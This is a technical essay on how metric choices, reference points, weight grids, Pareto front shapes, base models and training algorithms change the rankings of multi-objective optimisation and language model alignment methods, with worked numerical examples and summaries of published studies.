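The weighted sum has a tiny lead in hypervolume when the reference point is at (0, 0) or further from the front along the diagonal. The Tchebycheff method leads by 7% when the reference point is at (0.3, 0.3) and by 45% when it is at (0.6, 0.6). All 22 models are Pareto optimal, so the difference comes entirely from which part of the front the reference point emphasises.

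Zero is not a safe default reference point for reward models, because the zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every score while keeping the reference point at zero has the same effect as moving the point to (−0.5, −0.5). In the first example, this turns a tie into a win for B.

### Taking the point from the competitors

Lee and colleagues calculate the reference point from the results instead of setting it arbitrarily at zero. On each objective, they take the lowest score of any method at any weight setting and subtract a tenth of the range of scores. The rule is clear and reproducible, but a weak method can move the point.

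With only A and B in the comparison, scores on each objective run from 0.2 to 1. The rule puts the reference point at 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 on both objectives, and A has the larger hypervolume, 0.23 to 0.13. Now add a third method whose only model scores (−0.5, −0.5), worse than every other model on both objectives. The range grows to 1.5, the reference point drops to (−0.65, −0.65), and B has the larger hypervolume, 2.08 to 1.56, although neither A nor B has changed.

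Something similar could easily happen in alignment. The lowest score on an objective will often come from the end of the weight grid where that objective has no weight, because training there does nothing to protect it. One baseline that collapses at such a setting would then move the reference point for every method. Hypervolumes from two papers that use this rule are therefore not comparable, even with the same prompts and scorers, unless the papers include the same baselines.

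The reference point's effect on Lee and colleagues' rankings depends on the task. On harmlessness and helpfulness with BeaverTails prompts, MAESTRO's front lies outside the others in their plot, so the dominance guarantee means MAESTRO leads whatever the reference point. On the summary task, MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by only 0.008, so a small shift in the reference point could reverse the order.

Ishibuchi and colleagues (2018) suggest choosing the distance so that evenly spread solutions each contribute equally to the hypervolume. On a straight front with n evenly spaced models, including both ends, removing a middle model reduces the hypervolume by a square whose side is the gap between neighbours. Removing an end model reduces it by a rectangle whose sides are that gap and the distance from the reference point to the front's worst score. The two areas are equal when the distance equals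 the gap, which is the range divided by n − 1.

For 11 models, that is a tenth of the range, the same margin that Lee and colleagues subtract. But Ishibuchi starts from the nadir, the worst score on each objective among Pareto-optimal solutions, whereas Lee and colleagues start from the worst score of any model. If Lee and colleagues had ignored dominated models, the bad method in the example could not have moved the reference point. The equal-contribution argument for Ishibuchi's suggestion is limited to straight fronts. On curved fronts, as Ishibuchi notes, an evenly spread set doesn't have the highest hypervolume.

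### Changes of scale

Hypervolume handles units better than the inner-product score does. If a designer doubles every score on one objective and also doubles the reference point on that objective, every rectangle becomes twice as wide, so every hypervolume doubles and the order of the methods stays the same. Adding the same constant to the scores and the reference point leaves every hypervolume unchanged. A rule that calculates the point from the scores makes these adjustments automatically, but an evaluator who uses a fixed point has to move it by hand.

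This protection holds only for multiplying and adding. A transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can change the ranking even when the reference point moves with it. In the first example, A and B tie at 0.36 with the reference point at zero. Taking the square root of every score puts B ahead, 0.69 to 0.60, while squaring every score puts A ahead, 0.13 to 0.08. Neither transformation changes which model is better on either objective.

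Converting losses to scores by taking 1 ÷ loss gives extra credit to methods that do very well on an objective that is already easy for them. Cutting a loss from 2.0 to 1.9 adds 0.03 to the score, while cutting it from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.11.

### Counting more models

Adding a model to a set never reduces its hypervolume, and adding one in a gap on the front increases it. On the quarter circle, measured from zero, exact weighted-sum training at five evenly spaced weight settings gives a hypervolume of 0.653. Eleven settings give 0.737, and as the number of settings grows, the hypervolume approaches 0.785, the full area under the curve. The five-model set scores 11% lower than the 11-model set even though its models are trained equally well.

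Gu and colleagues compare methods using different numbers of models. They tested 11 weight settings for most methods but only five for weighted-sum training and MODPO, because both train a separate model for each setting and so need more compute. The five weighted-sum runs took about 2,270 GPU hours, whereas ParetoHqD took about 56 for all 11 settings.

The handicap of having fewer models is large enough to affect some of the rankings. On a straight front, with the reference point at the corner level with its two ends, 11 evenly spaced models have 20% more hypervolume than five. MODPO, with five models, scored 0.507. Rewards-in-Context, with 11, beat it by 25%, and much of that lead could come from the number of models. ParetoHqD scored about twice the 0.378 of weighted-sum training, a gap too large to come mainly from the number of models. Weighted-sum training also scored slightly higher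 than rewarded soups, despite having six fewer models. Evaluating every method at the same five settings would have required no extra training.

The number of models evaluated favours some families of method by design. Merging methods and models that take the weights as an input can cover 1,000 settings with little extra compute, while a method with a separate run per setting needs more compute for every point. Hypervolume also depends on how many of the models are distinct. In the door example, exact weighted-sum training returns only three distinct policies, however many weights the evaluator tries. If the mixture among them is even, their hypervolume with the reference point at zero is 0.33, compared with 0.458 for the Tchebycheff method's 11 distinct policies. Random mixtures of the weighted sum's two end models would cover the whole line and reach 0.49, but only if the evaluator counts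 them.

Ishibuchi describes a case from the 2022 paper, which compared four evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations. One of them, MOEA/D, splits the problem into many single-objective problems, each with its own weights. MOEA/D was clearly the worst of the four with the standard population of 210 but the best with a very large population, even though the total number of solutions examined was the same. When Ishibuchi and colleagues instead selected 210 solutions for each algorithm from everything it had examined, MOEA/D was again the best, so its final population of 210 had been a poor sample of what it had found. The talk generally recommends running each algorithm with its best settings, then comparing equal numbers of selected solutions.

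### Ratios with many objectives

A single model's hypervolume is the product of its distances from the reference point on each objective, so small differences compound. If one model's scores are 10% farther from the reference point than another's on every objective, its hypervolume is 21% larger with two objectives and 61% larger with five. The same difference in scores produces a larger percentage gap when the reference point is closer.

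Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *A Tale of Two Problems*. They use a weighted Tchebycheff method to decide how much each training dataset should count when fine-tuning a language model. The five objectives come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the score on each is 1 ÷ validation loss. With a 1-billion-parameter model, their method has a hypervolume of 0.0247, which is about 1,500 times that of an earlier method, MoCo (0.0000166), and about 35,000 times that of another, MOML (0.0000007).

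Taking the fifth root of such a ratio gives a rough average per objective. The results are about 4 and 8, which are still large but much more plausible. These figures are still based on distances from the reference point, which Zhang and colleagues do not give alongside the results.

Their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model shows how much the choice of reference point can affect hypervolume. The method's hypervolume is 4.87 and MoCo's is 0.000849, a ratio of about 5,700. They also report the ε-metric, which in its usual form is the factor by which one method would have to multiply all its scores to match or beat another method everywhere. The largest factor between any two methods is 1.239. If the reference point were zero, a factor of 1.239 on each of the five objectives could produce a hypervolume ratio of at most 1.239⁵, or 2.9. The reference point must therefore have been well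 above zero and close to MoCo's scores.

A hypothetical example shows how the reference point affects hypervolume ratios. Suppose one method scores 1 on all five objectives and another scores 1.239. With the reference point at zero, the second method's hypervolume is 2.9 times the first's. With the reference point at 0.95, the distances are 0.05 and 0.289, and the ratio is 5.78⁵, or about 6,450, although the second method's scores are 24% higher in both cases. When scores are close to the reference point, even the ranking of the losing methods can be unstable. MoCo's hypervolume was 24 times MOML's with the smaller model, but MOML's was 1,000 times MoCo's with the larger one.

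*APEX* (2026) shows the same effect in image generation, and its published scores are enough to recompute the hypervolumes. Its method puts rewards on a common scale and adjusts their weights during training, and the paper compares it with equal fixed weights. The four objectives are the accuracy of text inside the image, predicted human preference (PickScore), technical image quality and aesthetic appeal. With the untrained base model's scores as the reference point, APEX has 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights. The table compares the recomputed hypervolumes of the final models, including two trained on a single objective, for three reference points. APEX's result is set to 100 in each column.

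| Model | From the base model's scores | From early-training scores | From zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on PickScore only | 25 | 74 | 81 |
| Fixed equal weights | 9 | 43 | 93 |
| Trained on text accuracy only | 0 | 22 | 89 |

APEX comes first in every column, but its lead over fixed weights shrinks from a factor of 10.9 to 1.08. The model trained only on PickScore drops from second place to last. The model trained only on text accuracy raised that score from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume in the first column is zero because its aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.39 to 5.32, as did its image quality, from 4.07 to 4.06.

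The base model is a sensible reference point if no user would accept a model that is worse than the starting one on anything. Zero is harder to defend here, since no competitor scores close to it. So the shrinking ratio doesn't mean that APEX's improvement isn't real, but 10.9 is a poor description of its size. The paper also reports a ratio of 3.2, which uses the early-training point and counts ten checkpoints saved during each run. Both figures rest on one training run per method.

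### What papers report about the reference point

Recent alignment papers differ in how much they disclose about the reference point. The papers compared here include *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026), which trains shared starting models for groups of users with similar preferences and then adapts them to each user with 20 examples.

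| Paper | Objectives | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | Lowest score of any method, minus a tenth of the range |
| *APEX* | 4 | Base model's scores, or early-training scores when tracking progress |
| Gu and colleagues | 2 | Not in the main text |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Not in the main text |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | Not given with the results |

Five papers are too few to estimate how common each practice is, but they show that readers often cannot interpret a headline figure from the surrounding text. For example, Yang and colleagues report that shared starting models raise hypervolume on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness from 0.728 to 0.820, or 12.6%. That is roughly 4% for each of the three objectives, measured from a reference point that the main text does not state.

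Ishibuchi suggests reporting hypervolume from several reference points alongside other metrics. The most common alternative is inverted generational distance (IGD). The evaluator places many target points along the Pareto front, measures the distance from each to the nearest submitted model, and averages the distances, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues report both metrics. Their method had the highest or joint-highest hypervolume in 22 of 24 comparisons and the lowest or joint-lowest IGD in 21, so its lead does not depend on hypervolume alone.

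Alignment researchers do not know the true front, so IGD's target points have to come from trained models, which again lets the methods being compared influence the metric. IGD can also give a dominated set the better (lower) score. Suppose the target points on the quarter circle are its two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Models at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) have an IGD of 0.10. Models at (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) are at least as good on both objectives, but their IGD is 0.41 because they lie further from the ends. A variant called IGD+ counts only the objectives on which a model falls short of the target, and under it the two pairs tie at 0.10.

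## How the shape of a test problem decides the ranking

The clearest evidence that a benchmark's design can determine which method wins comes from evolutionary optimisation, where researchers compare algorithms on artificial problems. A formula defines each problem, so researchers know its Pareto front exactly and can change the front's shape and run the same algorithms again. When Hisao Ishibuchi's group did this, the algorithms that had led for years performed worse than one from 2002.

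Most comparisons use two collections of problems: DTLZ, named after its designers' initials, and WFG. Their objectives are losses, so lower is better. With three objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the front of the problem DTLZ1 is the flat triangle

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1, with no y below zero.

The fronts of DTLZ2–4 and WFG4–9 are curved versions of the same triangle, on which the squares of the three losses sum to 1.

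### A grid with the same shape as the front

Many evolutionary algorithms guide their search with a fixed set of weights. MOEA/D, for example, starts from evenly spaced weight vectors. With three objectives, these vectors fill the triangle w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, which has the same shape as DTLZ1's front. In one version, MOEA/D-PBI, each vector defines a ray from the ideal point (the best value of every objective). For each ray, the algorithm minimises a solution's distance from the ideal point, measured along the ray, plus five times its distance from the ray. On DTLZ1, the rays meet the front at evenly spaced points, so the solutions are evenly spread too. Three later algorithms, NSGA-III, MOEA/DD and θ-DEA, use the same rays with different rules for assigning solutions to them.

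NSGA-II is older and uses no weights. It prefers solutions that no other solution dominates and, among those, the ones with the most space around them. *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes how it fell out of favour. The developers of MOEA/D used DTLZ1 and DTLZ2 to show that their algorithm beat NSGA-II, and the developers of NSGA-III used DTLZ1–4 to show that theirs beat MOEA/D. Later studies of problems with many objectives mostly left out NSGA-II because researchers assumed it would lose.

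*Performance of Decomposition-Based Many-Objective Algorithms Strongly Depends on Pareto Front Shapes* (Ishibuchi, Setoguchi and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption by multiplying every objective by −1, so that the algorithms had to maximise what they had previously minimised, with the same formulas and constraints. The team ran eight algorithms 101 times on each of 52 standard problems (13 formulas with 3, 5, 8 or 10 objectives) and on each flipped version. The table shows the number of problems on which each algorithm had the best average result, based on percentages in a later summary, *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022).

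| Algorithm | Hypervolume, standard | Hypervolume, flipped | IGD, standard | IGD, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ-DEA | 27 | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| MOEA/DD | 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NSGA-III | 4 | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| NSGA-II | 4 | 14 | 6 | 36 |
| MOEA/D, four versions together | 5 | 13 | 6 | 12 |

The two algorithms that led on the standard problems won 39 of 52 by hypervolume, but only 6 of the flipped versions. By IGD, they won none of the flipped problems, while NSGA-II won 36. By hypervolume, NSGA-II overtook them on the flipped problems but finished behind NSGA-III.

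### Why the rays miss

Multiplying the losses by −1 turns the triangle upside down. After rescaling, the flipped DTLZ1 front is the set of points where the three losses sum to 2 and none exceeds 1. Its corners are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). A ray from the origin with weights w reaches the plane of this triangle at the point 2w, which lies on the front only if no weight is above 0.5. Of the 91 weight vectors that Ishibuchi's team used for three objectives, 10 give rays that pass inside the triangle, 18 give rays that touch its edges, and 63 give rays that miss it.

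The mismatch gets much worse with more objectives. With M objectives, the losses on the flipped front sum to M − 1, so a ray hits the front only if none of its weights exceeds 1/(M − 1). For ten objectives, that limit is one-ninth. Every vector in the team's grid of 275 has at least one weight of 0.3 or more, so none of the rays hits the front. None of the rays from their grids for five and eight objectives hits it either. For ten objectives, the weight vectors whose rays hit the front make up about one part in 387 million (9⁹) of all possible weight vectors.

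The algorithms handle rays that miss the front differently, which explains much of the new ranking. MOEA/D keeps one solution for every ray, so the solutions for rays that miss pile up on the front's boundary. NSGA-III, θ-DEA and MOEA/DD assign each solution to its nearest ray, so several solutions share the few rays that hit. NSGA-III chooses the extra solutions at random, which spreads them out a little. θ-DEA chooses the next best by the same criterion as the first, so its extra solutions are nearly copies.

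Another version of MOEA/D draws its rays from the worst values of the objectives instead of the best, which turns the grid upside down to match the flipped front. With a suitable penalty setting, it was the only algorithm tested that found an even spread of solutions on the flipped DTLZ1.

However, the flip also made the fronts much larger and reversed their curvature. A large front favours an algorithm that spreads its solutions widely, as NSGA-II does. Ishibuchi's team acknowledge that the flip does not isolate the effect of the inverted triangle.

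### Eighteen types of problem

A 2020 study by Ishibuchi and colleagues separates these effects by building 18 types of problem from three properties. The front can be flat, bulging or dented, and its triangular outline can be upright or inverted. As solutions approach the front, the region of attainable losses can narrow (as in DTLZ), keep its size (as in WFG) or widen (as in the flipped DTLZ problems). The study compared NSGA-II with MOEA/D, NSGA-III, MOEA/DD and θ-DEA on every type, with 51 runs of each.

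With both eight and ten objectives, NSGA-II had the highest hypervolume on seven of the nine types with inverted fronts and two of the nine with upright fronts. The orientation of the triangle therefore matters even when the curvature and the attainable region vary. The total of nine wins depends on the metric, though. With ten objectives, NSGA-II won on eight types by IGD+, six by IGD, and five by hypervolume with a closer reference point.

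NSGA-II scored zero hypervolume on three types of problem, all with an upright triangular front and a region that narrows towards it. DTLZ1–4 belong to two of these types. On such problems, a solution can have losses of (0.000001, 0.000001, 100). This solution is terrible, but another can dominate it only by matching its almost perfect values on the first two objectives. NSGA-II therefore keeps it, especially because the algorithm favours solutions in empty regions. With ten objectives, NSGA-II finished farther from the front than random search did. Adding a tiny multiple of each solution's distance from the front to all of that solution's losses greatly reduced the problem.

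The formulas that make the standard problems unusually hard for NSGA-II also have features that help it. With ten objectives, a small random change to a solution has a 511 in 512 chance of producing a version that neither dominates the original nor is dominated by it, so comparing by dominance gives almost no guidance. But in DTLZ and WFG, one group of variables controls only the distance from the front. Changing these variables usually improves every objective or worsens every objective, which gives NSGA-II a clear signal that may be absent in real problems.

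A harder problem can reverse a ranking for a different reason. The objectives in the HTNY19 test problem share no such distance variables, so the front is hard to reach. Ishibuchi and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of MOEA/D on it: weighted sum, Tchebycheff and PBI. With ten objectives, only the weighted sum ever scored above zero on hypervolume, and that took thousands of generations. With seven, it led before the 20th generation but came last after the 50th, so the ranking depended on when the run was stopped. The weighted sum moves quickly because it accepts any change that lowers the total loss, but many of its weight settings end up sharing the same few solutions.

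### Are triangular fronts realistic?

The corner (1, 0, 0) of an upright triangle is a solution with the worst loss on the first objective and the best possible loss on the other two. If we drop the first objective, this solution is perfect on everything that remains. The same holds whichever objective we drop, and for any number of objectives. The objectives therefore conflict only when all of them are present, which is rare for real goals.

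For an alignment benchmark with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, an upright triangle would mean that one model could reach the best attainable scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness and lose only on humour. Lee and colleagues found that their scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed on about three pairs in four, so that shape is implausible for such a benchmark.

*Regular Pareto Front Shape is not Realistic* (2019) examines problems whose objectives were generated independently instead of derived from a chosen front, and finds that their fronts are inverted triangles. The normal model of reward scores, used earlier to show the effect of correlation, gives the same result. With three uncorrelated objectives and a fixed KL divergence, the attainable gains form part of a sphere. A model trained on one objective alone gains 1 on it and nothing on the other two, so each corner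 is the best point for one objective and the worst on the front for the others.

Ishibuchi's team admit that the flipped DTLZ problems are extreme in the opposite way, because optimising one objective always gives the worst values on all the others. Neither version is neutral, so the obvious next step is to test on practical problems. Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020) assembled 16 of them in *An Easy-to-use Real-world Multi-objective Optimization Problem Suite* because they suspected that the unrealistic properties of artificial problems could make algorithms look better or worse than they are.

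A 2023 comparison then ranked ten algorithms on artificial and real-world problem collections. In his talk, Ishibuchi shows that NSGA-II came last on DTLZ but did well on DDMOP, a set of seven real-world problems, while PREA did poorly on DTLZ and came first on DDMOP. The three real-world collections gave similar rankings, clearly different from the DTLZ ranking, and the flipped WFG problems gave a ranking similar to theirs. This is good evidence that a decade of progress on DTLZ came partly from fitting algorithms to DTLZ. It doesn't show that an inverted triangle is always the right test shape, since many real-world fronts are irregular.

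### Problems with a built-in dent

Curvature can decide a contest even with two objectives, where a triangle shrinks to a line and there is nothing to turn upside down. Going back to scores, where higher is better, suppose the front is

r₂ = (1 − √r₁)².

This curve runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) through (0.25, 0.25), well below the straight line between its ends. A weighted sum returns (0, 1) whenever the weight on the first objective is below 0.5, and (1, 0) whenever it is above. At equal weights, both ends score 0.5, while the balanced point scores only 0.25. The Tchebycheff method, which measures shortfalls from the best score of 1 on each objective, returns a different point at each of the 11 usual weight settings.

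| Method | Distinct models | Hypervolume from zero | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0 | 0.773 |
| Tchebycheff | 11 | 0.129 | 0.594 |
| Random mixtures of the weighted sum's two models | 11 | 0.450 | 0.700 |

On this front, the choice of metric decides the ranking before any model is trained. Hypervolume favours the Tchebycheff method because the weighted sum reaches only the ends of the curve. Each end scores zero on one objective, so its rectangle has no area, and the weighted sum gets zero however well it trains. The inner-product score favours the weighted sum instead. The bottom row shows the result of picking a model at random, using the weight on each objective as the probability of picking that objective's model. These mixtures beat the Tchebycheff method on both metrics, so a dented test problem favours the Tchebycheff method only if the benchmark forbids random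 mixing or doesn't credit it.

DTLZ2 is a widely used test problem whose objectives are losses. Its front, on which the squares of the objectives sum to 1, therefore curves away from the ideal point, and a weighted sum can find only the corners. With three objectives and the reference point that Ishibuchi's team used, the three corners alone have a hypervolume of 1.1³ − 1, or 0.331. In their experiments, the weighted-sum version of MOEA/D scored 0.332, against 0.744 for the PBI version. On the flipped problem, where the front bulges outwards, the same weighted-sum version had the highest hypervolume of all eight algorithms, 0.707.

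Papers on alignment and multi-task learning also use small artificial problems, and the design of each problem largely determines what it can test. The toy problem in *MGDA-DECOUPLED* has no trade-off, so it can compare speed but can't test whether weighted sums miss balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues create a dent in the trade-off curve by making their model too small for its tasks, and Roijers and colleagues create one by restricting an agent to one repeated action. Because these dents are built in, a reader has to ask whether the real task has one too.

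The bandit problem in *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026), by contrast, favours the weighted sum on coverage. A bandit is a one-step decision problem in which the learner picks among actions with uncertain rewards. The analysis includes a KL penalty and assumes conditions under which a weighted sum can reach every point on the front. The paper therefore uses the problem to study a different fault, which is that evenly spaced weights produce models that are unevenly spaced along the front.

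### Even weights and uneven models

Even when a weighted sum can reach the whole front, an even grid of weights can leave large parts of it empty. Take the outward-bulging front r₂ = 1 − r₁³ and put weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 on the first objective. The weighted sum is w·r₁ + (1 − w)(1 − r₁³). Setting its derivative to zero gives

r₁ = √(w ÷ (3(1 − w))),

which reaches 1 at w = 0.75. Above that weight, the best point is always the end of the curve.

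| Weight on objective 1 | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

Eleven training runs produce nine distinct models. The models at weights 0.6 and 0.7 are four times as far apart as those at 0.2 and 0.3. A user who wants a model near (0.8, 0.49) has no close option, although the weighted sum could produce exactly that model at a weight of about 0.66.

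Jiang and colleagues describe the weight as a dial that moves the model along the front at a varying speed. Adding up the distance travelled as the weight goes from 0 to 1 gives the length of the front, and dividing the distance travelled so far by that length gives the fraction covered at each weight. Their method, SURF, inverts this relationship to find the weight for a chosen position, such as halfway along the front. If the front is unknown, SURF trains models at a few weights, estimates the distances between their scores, and repeats with better-chosen weights. They prove that the error in the estimate shrinks quickly to a floor that depends on the number of models. They also report more even coverage than rival methods in control tasks and language model alignment, with the same training budget.

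On the cubic front, the halfway weight is about 0.575. Spacing 11 models evenly along the curve would put five of the weights between 0.63 and 0.75, a stretch in which the usual grid has only one. Hypervolume measured from zero would rise from 0.68 to 0.71 with no extra training runs. (Jiang and colleagues assume that every change in weight moves the model, so their proof doesn't strictly cover a front with a flat stretch of weights like this one.)

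The KL penalty used in alignment doesn't prevent uneven spacing. In the door example, with β at 0.1, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases average helpfulness by 0.22, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by 0.007. In the normal model with a fixed β, however, the average scores are a linear function of the weights, so equal steps in weight give equal steps in score. An evaluator has to plot the trained models to see whether their spacing is even.

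Whether uneven spacing is a fault depends on what the weights mean. If a weight of 0.9 is an exchange rate, users at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 all prefer the same model, and the duplicates do no harm. If users instead choose from a set of models, the gaps matter much more. Gaps also lower hypervolume, so a method can score higher on that metric by choosing better weights, even if it trains each model no better.

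### Grids for three or more objectives

With two objectives, a grid has only two edge settings. With three, the settings on the edges of the weight triangle give at least one objective zero weight, and they can make up most of the grid. PARM's grid has 36 settings, of which 30 lie on the edges. An evenly spaced grid of the same size, in steps of one-seventh, would have 21 on the edges and 15 inside.

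This difference is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose method X scores 0.1 higher than method Y at every edge setting and 0.3 lower at every interior one. X then leads by 0.033 on average over PARM's grid, while Y leads by 0.067 over the even grid. The only change between the two grids is the share of imaginary users who care about all three objectives. A grid of mostly edge settings therefore suits methods that handle pairs of objectives well and provides little information about three-way compromises.

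An even grid doesn't fully solve the problem, because more of its points also lie on the edges as objectives are added. For ten objectives in steps of 0.1, Ishibuchi's team count 92,378 weight vectors, and only the one with equal weights gives every objective some weight. That grid is far too big to use, so the algorithms they tested combine two smaller layers. The outer layer has 220 vectors, each with at most three non-zero weights. The inner layer has 55, moved halfway towards the centre so that every weight is at least 0.05. None of these 275 vectors matches a user who weights all ten objectives equally.

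Compute also limits grids in alignment. A full grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues needed about 102 GPU hours for 11 separate weighted-sum runs, so 66 runs at the same rate would take about 610. This tempts evaluators to drop settings, and the ones they keep determine which compromises the benchmark measures. Drawing weights at random from the whole triangle would put almost none exactly on an edge, where one objective has zero weight. That is defensible if most users care at least slightly about every objective.

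### What carries over to language models

The inverted triangle has no effect on most alignment benchmarks because they use two objectives. With M = 2, a ray hits the front if no weight exceeds 1, which is always true. With three or more objectives, some rays can miss the front, but this only affects methods that treat weights as a direction from the ideal point. Tchebycheff methods do something similar, so many of their weight settings could land on the boundary of the front in a three-objective benchmark. A weighted sum instead selects points by the slope of the front, so an even grid of weights bunches models together.

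The curvature of the front affects the ranking at any number of objectives. Apart from limits on what the network can represent, language models that sample their responses have convex fronts in average scores, so they are closer to the flipped problems than to DTLZ2. The weighted sum's very poor results on DTLZ2 are therefore weak evidence of how it will do in alignment.

NSGA-II's trouble with non-dominated solutions is specific to algorithms that maintain a population, but evaluators can make a similar mistake if they count how many non-dominated models a method produces. The model that learned to write four-token summaries may well have been the most concise model anyone could train. If so, no other model would dominate it, and the method would get credit for producing it even though almost no reader would want it.

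The largest difference is that a language model's front doesn't come from a formula. It depends on the prompts, the scorers, the base model and how long training runs, so a developer can't design a weight grid to fit it in advance, which makes deliberate matching between method and front less likely. The lack of a formula also rules out the simplest diagnostic, inverting the front while keeping everything else fixed. Replacing a scorer changes the front's shape, but also what the objective means and which quirks training can exploit.

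Methods can overspecialise even to test problems that aren't defined by a formula, if researchers keep reusing a small set of tasks. UniARM and PARM already use the same dataset, split, scorers and weight grid. In evolutionary optimisation, the weakness went unnoticed partly because researchers stopped including NSGA-II in their comparisons. The safety comparisons built on PKU-SafeRLHF leave out Tchebycheff and constraint methods, so they can't show whether those methods would do better on another kind of front.

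Ishibuchi suggests that developers show their algorithm works on a chosen class of problems, instead of implying that it works everywhere. For PARM, that class would be red-team prompts scored by two strongly conflicting reward models. Claims about everyday requests or compromises among three objectives would need separate tests.

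## Comparing methods on equal terms: base models, tuning and repeated runs

Two teams can use the same prompts, scorers and metric and still rank methods differently, because scores also depend on the base model, the training settings and random variation between runs. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Lu and Jiang, who ran what they describe as the first systematic comparison of aggregation methods for language models.

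The study tested nine methods besides its own, COVER. Five combine the rewards: the weighted sum with equal weights, a constraint method, smoothed Tchebycheff, dynamic reward weighting (which shifts the weights during training) and PAMA (which applies MGDA's shortest-average rule to rewards). The other four combine the gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL (which treats the combination as a bargaining problem) and FAMO (which tries to make all the losses fall at similar rates). The experiments cover nine base models, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and six datasets, but not every combination of them. On four of the datasets, the reported comparison includes only the weighted sum and COVER, and the larger models were mostly trained with only one or two methods.

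### One base model or another

The fullest comparison uses MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang ran all ten methods on three small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They define cross-objective interference as a fall in one objective from its peak while another improves after that peak. The fall must exceed both the usual step-to-step noise and 15% of the range the objective covered during the run.

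The table shows how many of the ten methods met this definition under two training algorithms. REINFORCE is the classic policy-gradient method, and GRPO is a newer one that limits how much each update can change a token's probability.

| Base model | REINFORCE | GRPO | Weighted sum flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 8 | 10 | Under both |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 | 9 | Under both |
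| Qwen3-1.7B, pretrained | 1 | 1 | Under REINFORCE only |

Interference therefore affected 19 of the 30 REINFORCE runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. (For GRPO, the paper's main text counts 21 runs, one more than its breakdown by model.)

A benchmark built on Qwen3-1.7B with REINFORCE would make the weighted sum look like the worst method, because it is the only one that interferes, and its accuracy falls 0.20 from its peak. The same benchmark with GRPO would show no problem, because the weighted sum and COVER tie at 0.62. On the pretrained Qwen2.5 model with REINFORCE, the weighted sum loses 0.14 and looks better than MGDA, which loses 0.42.

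The definition of interference measures losses from a peak, so a flagged run may still have learned a lot. On the pretrained Qwen2.5 model, accuracy under the weighted sum started at 0.02, peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36. A developer who stopped at the peak would have seen no interference. The failure is clearer on the instruction-tuned model, where accuracy fell from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA. PAMA was flagged there too, but only for a fall of 0.04 in a run that hardly changed the model. The threshold is a share of the observed range, so even a small fall can cross it when the range is tiny.

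Larger models vary as well. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51, and two instruction-tuned models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, ended well below where they started (0.74 to 0.51, and 0.50 to 0.38). Qwen3-8B improved on everything, with accuracy rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another. Its responses stayed much longer, at about 650 tokens compared with about 100 for the others. One possible explanation is that it learned to be brief while keeping the working it needed.

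Lu and colleagues introduced dynamic reward weighting in an earlier paper, whose main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model on which the objectives improve together. They report that on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses were consistently less accurate and their methods gave limited gains. A reader who saw only the main experiments would overestimate how well the methods work on other models.

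Studies of helpfulness and harmlessness usually use a single base model. Li and colleagues used Mistral-7B on both of their datasets, and Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B throughout. Their rankings may hold on other models, but this is worth checking because the conclusion from one mathematics benchmark changed between two small models from the same developer.

### The covariance rule

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a rule about a single training step. With the KL penalty, an idealised step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × total) before rescaling, where η is the step size and the total is the response's combined score. For small η, the net multiplier is about 1 + η × (total − average total), so the average score on any objective changes by approximately

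η × Cov(score on that objective, total),

averaged over prompts, where the covariance (Cov) is positive if the two scores tend to rise together. For a weighted sum, it splits into parts: the objective's own variance times its weight, plus its covariance with each other objective times that objective's weight. An objective falls when the negative parts outweigh its own variance.

Their simplest case has two possible responses, and it is easy to fill in with numbers. Suppose a model answers a problem either with a long, untidy solution that is correct, scoring 1 on accuracy and 0 on clarity and conciseness, or with a short, tidy answer that is wrong, scoring 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 1/3 and 2/3. If the model gives each answer half the time, the covariance between accuracy and the total is

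0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.083.

With η at 0.3, the rule predicts that accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.475, and the exact update agrees to three decimal places. After 30 such steps, accuracy is below 0.05.

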